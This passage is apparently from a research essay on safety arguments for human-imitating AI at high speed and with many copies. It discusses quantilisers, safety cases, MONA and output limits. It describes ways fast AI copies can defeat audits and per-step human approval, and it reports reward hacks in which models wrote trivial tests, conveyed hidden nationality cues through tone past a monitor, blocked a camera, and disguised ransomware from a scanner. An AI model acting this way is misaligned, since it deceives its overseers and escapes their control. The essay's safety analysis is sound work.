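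Suppose the company accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per calendar year that a worker commits a grave act. If the risk is constant over subjective time, the accelerated imitation meets this standard only if the engineer's own risk is below about 1 in 10 million a year. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million person-years with no cases.

Some employers could reasonably compare risk per unit of work instead of per day. If a company would otherwise hire a thousand engineers to do the same work, it would accept their combined risk, so the step-matched comparison is the fair one. But if nobody would otherwise do the work, all the risk is additional, and the benefits of the work have to justify it.

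Conjecture wants systems that are as safe as humans, for the same reasons that humans are safe. Another part of its proposal weakens this comparison with a trusted person. Conjecture expects that emotions, values and desires are mostly separate from human-like thinking, and that developers can largely leave them out, which would make it easier to give an emulation new tasks. But the engineer's low risk of selling customer data probably depends on her values at least as much as on her reasoning. An emulation of her reasoning without those values is a different worker with an unknown risk. Conjecture partly accepts this, saying that a malicious or negligent user could still do great harm with an emulation.

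In a note, Conjecture also says that it does not regard humans as inherently aligned, or as robust to 100,000 years of recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly makes itself more capable. In its view, the advantage of human-like systems is that people know the conditions in which human thinking works acceptably. A single emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would take a century to live through 100,000 subjective years, and a thousand of them would together take about five weeks. Emulations would leave the familiar conditions much sooner than that. An emulated programmer, for example, could begin to rewrite its own software on the first day.

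### "It cannot cause the harm, because no person could"

Suppose the company learns at 6 p.m. on a Friday that its hundred million lines of code may contain a dangerous fault. The company will take the affected service offline at 6 a.m. on Monday. Until then, anyone who finds the fault can steal customer data.

1. No person could search all the code by Monday morning.
2. The imitation can do only what a person could do.
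3. So the imitation cannot search all the code by Monday morning.

The word "could" changes meaning between the premises. A person who read one line a second for all 60 hours, without sleeping, would read 216,000 lines, or about 0.2% of the code. But the engineer could read all of it in fourteen working years, so in that sense a person could do it. The imitation reads it all in 28 hours and finishes on Saturday night.

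The argument is valid if it assumes a clock-matched bound on the imitation. The probability that one person finishes the search by Monday is zero, so a bound with $f(0)=0$ makes the imitation's probability zero too. A per-step bound or a step-matched outcome bound doesn't help, because neither limits how many steps the imitation can take by Monday.

The bound also has to count copies. A thousand copies at human speed could divide the code, so that each reads 100,000 lines in 28 hours. Each copy reads less than half of what a sleepless person could read by Monday, so each copy on its own is within the bound. Together they finish the search. For $N$ copies with speed-up factor $s$, the condition should therefore apply to all of them jointly:

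$$P^{N\text{ copies}}_{sC}(E)\le f\big(P^{M\text{ people}}_{C}(E)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the number of people in the comparison. "No person could" means $M$ is 1. If the company is already protected against a group of ten dishonest employees, $M$ can be 10.

"No person could" is also a claim about people with today's methods. One reader of Conjecture's proposal pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic before they had place-value notation and became surprisingly good at it afterwards. Nobody knows the upper limits of human ability, and a system with a thousand subjective years could find methods that people haven't found yet.

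Another reader thought the idea might be easy to write into law, as a rule that an AI can't do anything you couldn't pay an employee to do. The rule is attractively simple, but it has the same ambiguity, because the company could pay the engineer to read all its code if it were willing to wait fourteen years. A workable version would have to say how many employees the company could pay, and for how long.

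### A limit per token

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes compared with people, because a system vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. This proposal also depends on a measure of single steps, since OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the limits.

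Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token of a text. For a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on token prediction is key to understanding advances in AI. He wants developers to agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

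This limit works in the opposite direction from a per-step bound, because it stops models from matching human writers more closely than a set point. Averaged over many texts by people, the logarithm of a model's perplexity is the inherent unpredictability of the texts plus the KL divergence per token from their writers to the model, so a lower perplexity means a closer match. The proposal treats accurate prediction as a sign of intelligence, which is plausible because predicting what experts in many fields will write requires much of what they know.

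But a limit on perplexity doesn't limit results, as Pachocki acknowledges. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, one of his caveats is that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing, greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure this effect in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity of the underlying base model, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity can at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if developers responded to a limit by putting all their effort into other methods.

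Perplexity is an average per token, so it doesn't change with a model's speed or the number of copies running. If the aim is to keep humans able to control AI, other evaluations will have to cover both.

### "Laws, employers and ordinary checks already cope with people"

This argument transfers our experience with institutions to the imitation:

1. Laws, employers and routine checks keep the harm that workers do within tolerable limits.
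2. These arrangements work for any worker whose abilities are within the human range.
3. The imitation's abilities are within the human range.
4. So the same arrangements will keep the imitation's harm within tolerable limits.

Conjecture makes a version of this argument to explain why it wants to keep AI in the human regime. It thinks ordinary laws and regulations would fail for more capable systems because those rules implicitly depend on human limits, and nobody could guarantee that such systems stay within them.

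Institutions often assume limits on how much a person can do in a given time. Suppose the engineer makes 20 changes to the code in a 40-hour week, and an auditor, who can read up to 50 changes a week, reads all of them. Her imitation, running around the clock at 1,000 times human speed, makes 84,000 changes a week. If one of them is harmful, the chance that the auditor reads it is about 0.06%. The audit worked because nobody could make more than 50 changes in a week, which is a clock-matched bound on one particular event. The bound also has to apply to all copies combined, because 4,200 copies each working a 40-hour week at human speed would also make 84,000 changes.

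Conjecture's test of replacing people with emulations requires the same kind of bound. If the company replaces the engineer with a fast imitation, the audit no longer works. By this test, a system that reasons exactly as she does at every step but runs a thousand times faster is not a cognitive emulation, so the test is stricter than the aim of copying human reasoning.

Even at human speed and with the same number of workers, copies can fail the test. Suppose two people must approve every release, and each misses a serious fault 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.25% of the time. If the company replaces one of them with an emulation, that rate need not change. If it replaces both with the same emulation, and the two copies make the same mistakes, a serious fault gets through 5% of the time, twenty times as often. A bound on each copy separately wouldn't reveal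 this.

Some institutions also rely on deterrence. People fear prison, dismissal and the contempt of their colleagues, and Conjecture acknowledges that laws assume emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits as well as limits on ability. The argument therefore needs a bound on what the imitation does under these institutions, not just on its abilities. An emulation without fear or shame could have the same abilities as the engineer and still ignore a threat that would stop her.

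The premise that institutions cope with people is also open to doubt. One reader strongly objected to Conjecture's claim that we have a lot of experience in building safe systems of people, citing the AI industry, where companies race each other despite the dangers. Another reader agreed that we are not very good at it, but pointed out that food companies no longer routinely put poison in food, as they did in Victorian times. The premise seems strongest for harms like theft, fraud and careless work, which institutions have dealt with many times. It is weaker for very large harms that a single organisation could cause, because institutions have little experience with them.

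### "A person approved every step"

Many companies could adopt this argument easily, because their software already asks people to confirm what AI agents do:

1. A person approved every step of the imitation's work.
2. People don't approve steps that look harmful.
3. So the work as a whole is harmless.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the imitation requests permission to delete the company's backups to free some space. The reviewer agrees because the live database is intact. Later the imitation requests approval to wipe the live database and rebuild it from a backup. She agrees because this is a routine repair and she believes the company has backups. Each step would have been harmless without the other, but together they destroy all the customer data. A careful reviewer might remember her earlier decision if the two requests came together, but the imitation could do a full working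 week of other steps between them in under three minutes.

Approving each step therefore constrains actions, and it limits outcomes only if we add a premise about how steps combine. One of several premises that would suffice is that the harm always requires a single step the reviewer can recognise, such as a command that deletes the only copy of something. The risk is then at most the number of times the imitation proposes such a step, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it.

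If the losses from separate steps add up, limiting the loss from each step also limits the total. Suppose no approved step can cost the company more than a penny. The total loss is then at most £72,000 in a working year at the engineer's speed, and at most £315 million in a calendar year at 1,000 times that speed.

A stronger premise uses a property that makes the harm impossible, such as the existence of an intact copy of the database that the imitation can't reach. If the property holds at the start and every approved step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps, at any speed. The reviewer then checks whether each step preserves the property, instead of whether it looks harmful. The argument needs such a property for every harm that matters, and it is hard to say what the property would be for harms like gradual loss of control over a company's decisions.

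The premise that a person approved every step, taken literally, also limits speed. A reviewer who spends one second on each of the imitation's steps would need a thousand years without sleep to approve one accelerated year. If the imitation waits for her approval, it works at human speed. In practice, a company that wants the speed has to let her approve larger pieces of work at once, so each approval covers many steps she hasn't looked at.

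Conjecture's plans depend partly on this kind of approval. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes systems that explain how they work in language people can follow, so that users can correct errors and change how the system solves a problem. Developers would build these systems from small components that automate parts of real work, which gives a person a good chance of noticing a bad component. But a person may approve a component once and then let it run many thousands of times, in combinations nobody has reviewed. For example, the engineer's routine for removing an old table might pass any review and still fail at 1,000 times human speed.

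### Can cognitive emulation be both slow and useful?

Readers of Conjecture's proposal raised the problem of speed soon after it appeared. One pointed out that developers could run many emulations together, much faster than people, creating something like a civilisation with thousands of years to plan its escape from human control. This reader still thought emulations would be less dangerous than other AI if they kept something like human values. Another replied that the proposal depends on people's ability to contain the system, not on its values, and that one human may be unable to contain another because a person can learn mental tricks that others can't understand.

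A later comment turned the problem into a dilemma. A single emulation at human speed does roughly what a company could hire a person to do. A thousand emulations at 1,000 times human speed would be a completely different system with its own internal pressures, and it would still need aligning. In eight hours of clock time, this group would do 8 million hours of thinking, or 4,000 working years.

The dilemma is too pessimistic about systems that run at human speed. No company can hire a thousand copies of its best engineer, and emulations might cost much less than her salary. A thousand copies at human speed would also stay roughly within a clock-matched bound for a team of a thousand equally good engineers, except for mistakes the copies share. So a range of useful systems exists between one emulation at human speed and a thousand at 1,000 times that speed.

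Conjecture wants to use bounded systems to vastly accelerate research on making much more capable AI safe, but systems within this range may not be useful enough for that. The commenter thought that one human-level mind at human speed couldn't solve any problem of this kind. Extra copies would help mainly with research that can be split into parts. The more the programme relies on speed, the less it can rely on the claim that the system's results stay within the human range.

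Conjecture's introduction, published a few months after the proposal, gives a partial answer. In it, Conjecture says it avoids autonomous agents and swarms and instead builds systems that keep a person in the loop. This would rule out a civilisation of independent copies, and waiting for a person's decisions would also slow the system down. But neither the proposal nor the introduction sets a speed limit. The commenter who posed the dilemma reported that someone from Conjecture had described the plan to them as a human-level system that is safe to run at human speed. If that second-hand account is accurate, at least one person at Conjecture thought the safety claim depended on speed.

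By 2026, the programme had become less prominent. Connor Leahy, who founded Conjecture, stopped being its chief executive that year and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Conjecture has been looking for partners to use Tactics, a tool for building AI software in which people can review every step, and describes it as the foundation of cognitive emulation. Tactics is most relevant to the approval argument, since a reviewable process helps people approve steps but doesn't show how the steps combine. Conjecture planned from the start to share few technical details, so outsiders have little basis for judging how close it came to bounding a system's abilities.

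### Time and speed in safety cases

A company that wants to rely on one of these arguments would normally include it in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The definition doesn't mention time or speed, but both belong in the context, along with the number of copies of the system.

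Writers on AI safety often distinguish two types of safety case. An inability argument is that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but wouldn't. The claim that no person could cause the harm leads to an inability argument, and the comparison with a trusted person leads to a trustworthiness argument. Predictability can support either. The arguments from ordinary checks and from approved steps depend partly on people outside the system.

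Raising the speed can force a developer to switch from one type of safety argument to the other. At human speed, the engineer's imitation can't search all the code over a weekend, so an inability argument is enough for that harm. At 1,000 times human speed it can, so the developer must instead argue that it wouldn't misuse what it finds. The imitation's behaviour at each step is the same at both speeds, so someone reading a safety case that describes the model but not its speed couldn't tell that the inability argument had failed.

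| Argument | Bound it needs | What the safety case has to state |
|---|---|---|
| We can predict it | Per-step, in the situations it actually meets | Which situations it will meet, including late in long runs |
| It is no likelier than a trusted person to cause the harm | Outcome bound, clock-matched if the risk is per day or year | The person's risk and the total exposure |
| No person could cause the harm | Clock-matched, counting copies | Speed, number of copies and the date |
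| Ordinary checks cope with people | Clock-matched, counting copies | The same, and how much each check can handle |
| A person approved every step | No bound follows from approval alone | How approved steps combine |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally in the form of comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Like the definition from Feakins and colleagues, its short description of a safety case doesn't specify time or speed, leaving both to whoever writes the safety case.

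OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Of these, alignment training is closest to a trustworthiness argument. The guidelines also recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, which bears on predictability. A model that recognises tests might behave differently in them, and its results would then be poor evidence about its behaviour in use.

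OpenAI's July post on long-running models comes closer to making an assumption about time. It warns that a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, the same concern about exposure that arises in the comparison with a trusted person. Its advice to match the length of real runs would help a developer estimate risk per run. Yearly risk also depends on how many runs the company starts each year, and faster models and more copies both increase that number.

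The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the finished model inside or outside the company. This makes a time assumption easier to state, because a training run has a planned number of agents and steps. But a safety case based on those numbers would not cover a deployment in which the same model runs longer, faster or in more copies.

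## How can a per-step bound be turned into a bound on outcomes, and at what cost?

A developer who has only a per-step bound can get an outcome bound by limiting whole plans instead of single actions, tightening the tolerance, shortening runs or making the system wait for people. Most of these methods give a step-matched bound. A clock-matched bound on every outcome must also limit how much the system gets done by a given date, and getting more done by then is the reason to run it fast. The simplest way to get a clock-matched bound is to cap thinking speed and the number of copies directly, which gives up the whole speed-up.

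### Quantilising whole plans

A quantiliser samples from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of what a trusted source would do, instead of taking the best option. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. If the engineer is the source and $q$ is 0.1, the system ranks everything she might do by how well it serves the goal. It then picks at random from the top tenth, where options she is likelier to choose also have a higher chance. If she picks option $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantiliser picks it with probability

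$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

So no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it would be with her. The expected amount of any harm is also at most ten times what it would be with her, even if the designers left that harm out of the goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as 10-fold for $q=0.1$ and 100-fold for $q=0.01$.

If a quantiliser chooses among plans for a whole working year, the engineer's one-in-a-billion risk of deleting the customer database rises to at most one in 100 million. A per-step KL tolerance of $10^{-9}$ nats allows a risk of up to 0.06% over the same year, which is 60,000 times as high. The gap arises because a KL limit applies to an average, so a very rare event can become far more likely, while a quantiliser limits the increase for each event.

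Quantilising each action separately gives a much weaker bound than quantilising a whole plan. Suppose a harm takes ten unusual actions in a row, and the engineer would choose each of them 1% of the time. She would complete the sequence once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A system that quantilises each action separately can choose each one 10% of the time, so it can complete the sequence once in $10^{10}$ attempts, which is $10^{10}$ times as often. If it quantilises the ten actions as one plan, the sequence becomes at most ten times as likely. Per-action quantilising allows the larger increase only for harms that need all ten actions. If any one of them is enough, the total risk rises only about tenfold. But for a harm that needs an unusual action at every one of the 7.2 million steps in a working year, the worst-case factor is $10^{7,200,000}$. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly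 in repeated games, where they have to choose many times.

Whole-plan sampling needs human plans of the right length. The accelerated year holds 31.5 billion steps, but the longest plans the engineer could supply cover a forty-year career, which the imitation finishes in just over three days. To fill the year, it would have to quantilise about 110 of these plans in sequence. The limit on a harm that one plan can cause is then about 1,100 times the risk of a single career. If a harm needs a contribution from every plan, the limit is $10^{110}$ times the engineer's own probability of causing it, which is too high to be useful.

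The system could instead draw its plans from the imitation. If it draws ten and carries out the best, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the imitation, because the system can choose only from those ten. But the imitation's errors then count too, so the cap on the chance of deleting the database in a working year becomes ten times 0.06%, or 0.6%. The company also needs a way to score ten year-long plans before carrying any out.

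Either way the bound is step-matched, with $f(p)=p/q$. If the imitation carries out one year-long plan and then stops until the next January, its results at the end of December are also within a factor of ten of hers. Its results on the first morning are not within that factor, because it finishes the plan in two hours.

### Quantilisers over many steps

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that act over many steps and may observe the wrong reward in some situations. Sampling among the highest-scoring policies doesn't solve this problem, because many of them may get their reward from the same faulty situation. For example, if a broken dashboard always displays a perfect score, every policy that ends by opening it ranks near the top. The paper therefore samples policies that get their reward from different situations. This method has a bound on regret,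 the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, but the paper calls it impractical because it needs extreme amounts of data and memory and too much computation.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests a simpler approach on three simulated tasks. Carey treated each episode as one choice, ranked recorded human episodes by a flawed score, and trained a network to copy the top fraction. The flawed scores rewarded a car for moving right instead of reaching the finish, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for points even when it trapped the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained only to maximise these scores exploited all three. For example, the car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

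The quantilisers beat the maximisers on every task, but they rarely beat plain imitation. Only the hopping-robot quantiliser with $q=0.01$ did substantially better than imitating all the recordings, and the car and pinball quantilisers did somewhat worse. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the robot task's 3,835 recorded episodes is about 38 episodes, while the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is about four.

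The theory also predicted the results poorly. Carey's guarantee holds if the score can overstate how well the system does but can't understate it by more than a fixed amount. Only pinball, of the three tasks, meets this condition, yet the quantilisers did best with the robot. The experiments support quantilising as a safer choice than maximising a flawed score, but they don't test the tenfold limit on rare harms, which would take far more episodes.

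### Smaller tolerances

Another method keeps the per-step bound and shrinks its tolerance in proportion to the speed-up, so a system running at 1,000 times human speed gets a thousandth of the tolerance at each step. A total KL budget has the same effect, because developers fix the sum over all steps in advance.

The resulting bound is step-matched, so even a tolerance of zero allows a perfect imitation to read the company's hundred million lines of code in 28 hours. The tolerance also has to cover all copies together, so ten copies get a tenth of it each.

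The main difficulty is gathering enough evidence. Suppose the imitation's only fault is that it occasionally does something the engineer would never do. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one step in a billion, reviewers have to check about 3 billion steps without finding a case, which is about as many steps as she takes in 420 working years. Preserving the 0.06% cap over the accelerated year requires a per-step tolerance of about $2.3\times10^{-13}$, and checking that takes 13 trillion steps, or 1.8 million of her working years.

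### Shorter runs

Developers can also end each run after a fixed number of steps, clear the system's memory and start again from the same state. If a run has 28,800 steps, one working day for a person, the imitation finishes it in 29 seconds and can complete just over a million runs in a calendar year.

This removes the need for a comparison with an engineer who works for a thousand years. Each run now has a step-matched bound against one day of her work, and employers have plenty of records of single days' work. Resets also stop the imitation's character from drifting over subjective centuries. If the imitation returns to the same point in her career after every subjective year, its risk of selling customer data stays at the starting 1 in 10,000 a year, and the total risk over the accelerated year is 9.5%, as in the constant-risk case.

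However, resets don't protect against a harm that a single run can cause. Suppose a flawed reward has pushed the imitation to use all of its $10^{-9}$ tolerance to make deleting the database more likely. The probability of deletion is then about two in a million per run and about 92% after a million runs, the same as for one unbroken run. Turning the per-run limit into a clock-matched bound also requires limiting the number of runs. One run per working day matches one engineer, and a hundred runs per day match a team of a hundred.

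Resets also clear only the imitation's memory. Files, messages and code changes remain, so one run can delete the backups and a later run, with no memory of the deletion, can wipe the live database. Clearing the files, messages and code changes too would throw away the work. Shorter runs also make long projects harder, because each run has to recover the earlier runs' context from notes. Ought's ten-minute relays got stuck for the same reason.

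### Training on one step at a time

Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a method that changes what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aim at reward hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the expected total of present and future rewards, so an early step can earn credit for setting up a later cheat. MONA trains the agent to maximise only

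$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues formalise this by asking what the agent could gain from controlling. An ordinary agent gains from controlling every later situation and reward. Under MONA, an agent choosing an action gains only from controlling the present situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about a single step.

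The first of three experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code passed, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same reward function for each step, and ten training runs of each gave the same pattern.

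In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and changing only the nationality changed its decisions. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

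The third was a small simulated grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block fall in. An ordinary agent learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, agents needed to plan further ahead to succeed, but some planning lengths still gave good results without cheating.

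The benefit depends on keeping real results out of the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the copy's result was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

MONA gives no outcome bound of either kind. It removes a reason training would give an agent to cheat over several steps, but the agent might still do so for other reasons, such as a character it acquired earlier in training. It also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected test cases and returns stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make steps short enough that a person can evaluate each one accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable damage. The experiments cover two-step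 tasks and a toy grid, so they provide little evidence about a run of billions of steps.

MONA suits fast systems in one respect: approval happens during training, so an overseer can spend a week on one judgement, or commission a research project, without making the finished system wait. But the overseer has to know how fast the system will run. Emailing a colleague, doing a day's other work and then deleting an old table looks sensible if the overseer imagines a person doing it. If the system finishes the day's work in 29 seconds, the colleague has almost no time to reply before the table is deleted.

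MONA makes systems less original. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it could still produce systems far more capable than people, because people can recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. But a system trained with MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players and turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

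### Waiting for answers

A system that asks people for help gives up speed in proportion to how often it asks. If it has a speed-up factor $s$, asks a question every $n$ steps and waits $w$ seconds for each answer, its effective speed-up is

$$s_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{n/s+w}.$$

At 1,000 times human speed, 1,000 steps take one second. If the engineer's imitation then waits a minute for an answer, it takes 61 seconds to do 1,000 seconds of human work, so its speed-up falls to about 16. The table gives the speed-up for other intervals, again with one-minute answers.

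| Steps between questions | Effective speed-up | Questions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1.1 | 1,438 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1,416 |
| 10,000 | 143 | 1,234 |
| 100,000 | 625 | 540 |
| 1,000,000 | 943 | 82 |

The imitation's effective speed-up can't exceed $n/w$, however fast it thinks. With a question every 1,000 steps, even an infinitely fast system would work less than 17 times as fast as a person. The first row uses the average rate at which the help-seeking imitator asked questions in the simulated travel agency. At that rate, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person works only 12% faster.

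The loss of speed in the last row is small only if someone is on duty day and night and understands each question at once. If the engineer answers only during an eight-hour day, the imitation stops soon after she goes home, and its speed-up over the 24 hours falls to about 325. It also does a million seconds of work between questions, or about seven of her working weeks, and nobody can review that in a minute. If someone is always on duty but takes an hour over each answer, the speed-up is 217. Running more copies while some wait would recover the lost output, but someone would have to answer each copy's questions.

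A guarantee about outcomes depends on the rule for when to ask for help, and waiting for the answers is not enough by itself. The help-seeking imitator has such a rule, with a loose step-matched bound. It asks less often as the run goes on, so its early work would be the slowest.

### Bounding every outcome

A clock-matched bound on every event limits good results as well as bad ones. Suppose the company in the weekend search example wants the imitation to find the dangerous fault before Monday morning. If the fault is equally likely to be anywhere in the code, one person working without sleep has about a 0.2% chance of finding it by then. With $f(p)=p$, the imitation's chance can be no higher. If the bound instead compares the imitation with a hundred people who divide up the code, the limit rises to about 22%.

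Under a bound of this kind, the company would still have a cheaper worker, but a fast imitation would not produce any result beyond what the people in the comparison could achieve.

The alternative is to apply the clock-matched bound only to a list of harmful events, still counting all copies together.

For the weekend search, the list might contain the theft of customer data, the loss of the last copy of the database and the release of unreviewed code. Finding the fault is not on the list, so the imitation can read at full speed, prepare a repair on Saturday night and leave it for a person to check. The reviewer has only one repair to read, and the company keeps nearly all the benefit of the speed.

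The company can enforce much of this list from outside. It can keep a backup where the imitation can't reach it and have the release system refuse unapproved code. If these barriers hold, they hold for any number of steps and copies, so the bound is clock-matched. A barrier with a small chance of failing at each attempt doesn't give a clock-matched bound, since a fast system can make many more attempts.

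Farquhar and colleagues describe similar precautions, such as a safe envelope for software that manages a data centre, or a rule that stops a computer-using agent from fully deleting a file. They consider such rules sensible but limited to well-understood settings, where developers know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about any given result. A rule against the delete command would not stop a system from losing a database by overwriting it, encrypting it and losing the key, or cancelling its storage account. The list should therefore name results rather than commands, although results are harder for a barrier to detect.

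### Can the list be complete?

Some researchers doubt that any list of harms could be good enough. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning, in which designers add explicit limits to a flawed reward, "simply shifts the difficulty" from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. A designer who could list everything that matters could have included it in the reward.

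Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that when resources are limited, a system that optimises only some of the things people care about can, in plausible settings, do arbitrarily large damage to the rest. This makes the omissions from the list look worse, because a strong optimiser could sacrifice a missing item whenever doing so helped with its goal. The argument applies less to an imitation of the engineer that has no goal beyond acting as she would.

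Cohen and colleagues showed that simple unprecedented events keep occurring however long the record gets, so a list based on past harms will also miss some of them.

Farquhar and colleagues describe how enforcement can fail even for a harm that someone anticipated. An agent that earns money through a computer discovers that it can email ransomware. Its developers scan outgoing code and use the scanner's warnings in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning may then teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to avoid this, because compressing the code doesn't look useful to an overseer who judges the step, even one who never thought about ransomware.

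A developer could reply that an incomplete list is still useful if a weaker bound covers everything else. Listed harms would have a clock-matched bound, and unlisted ones a step-matched bound from quantilising or careful copying. This is reasonable for very rare harms, such as deleting the database, whose risk stays tiny even over the accelerated year.

The reply fails for harms that exist only because the system is fast. Suppose that while reading the code, the engineer would find a doubtful passage every 200 lines and email a polite question to the colleague who wrote it. She would send 500,000 of these emails over fourteen working years, and nobody would mind. The imitation sends them all by Saturday night. Each of the company's 5,000 engineers gets about a hundred, and the team on call misses a real alarm among them. A step-matched bound permits this, because she would eventually have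 sent the same emails. Anyone compiling the list from past mistakes would have left it out too, because no employee could have sent so many in a weekend. A clock-matched bound on every event would have prevented it without anyone having to foresee it.

A partial answer is to list quantities instead of harms. The company could limit how many emails, code changes and payments leave the imitation's workspace each day to roughly what one person or one team produces, without limiting how fast it reads and thinks. This would stop the flood of emails and keep the weekend search useful, because that search takes a lot of reading but only one repair. It would be more restrictive for work that consists mostly of dealing with other people or changing live systems. It also wouldn't limit the effect of any single message, and an imitation held to a few emails a day could spend subjective months on each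 one.
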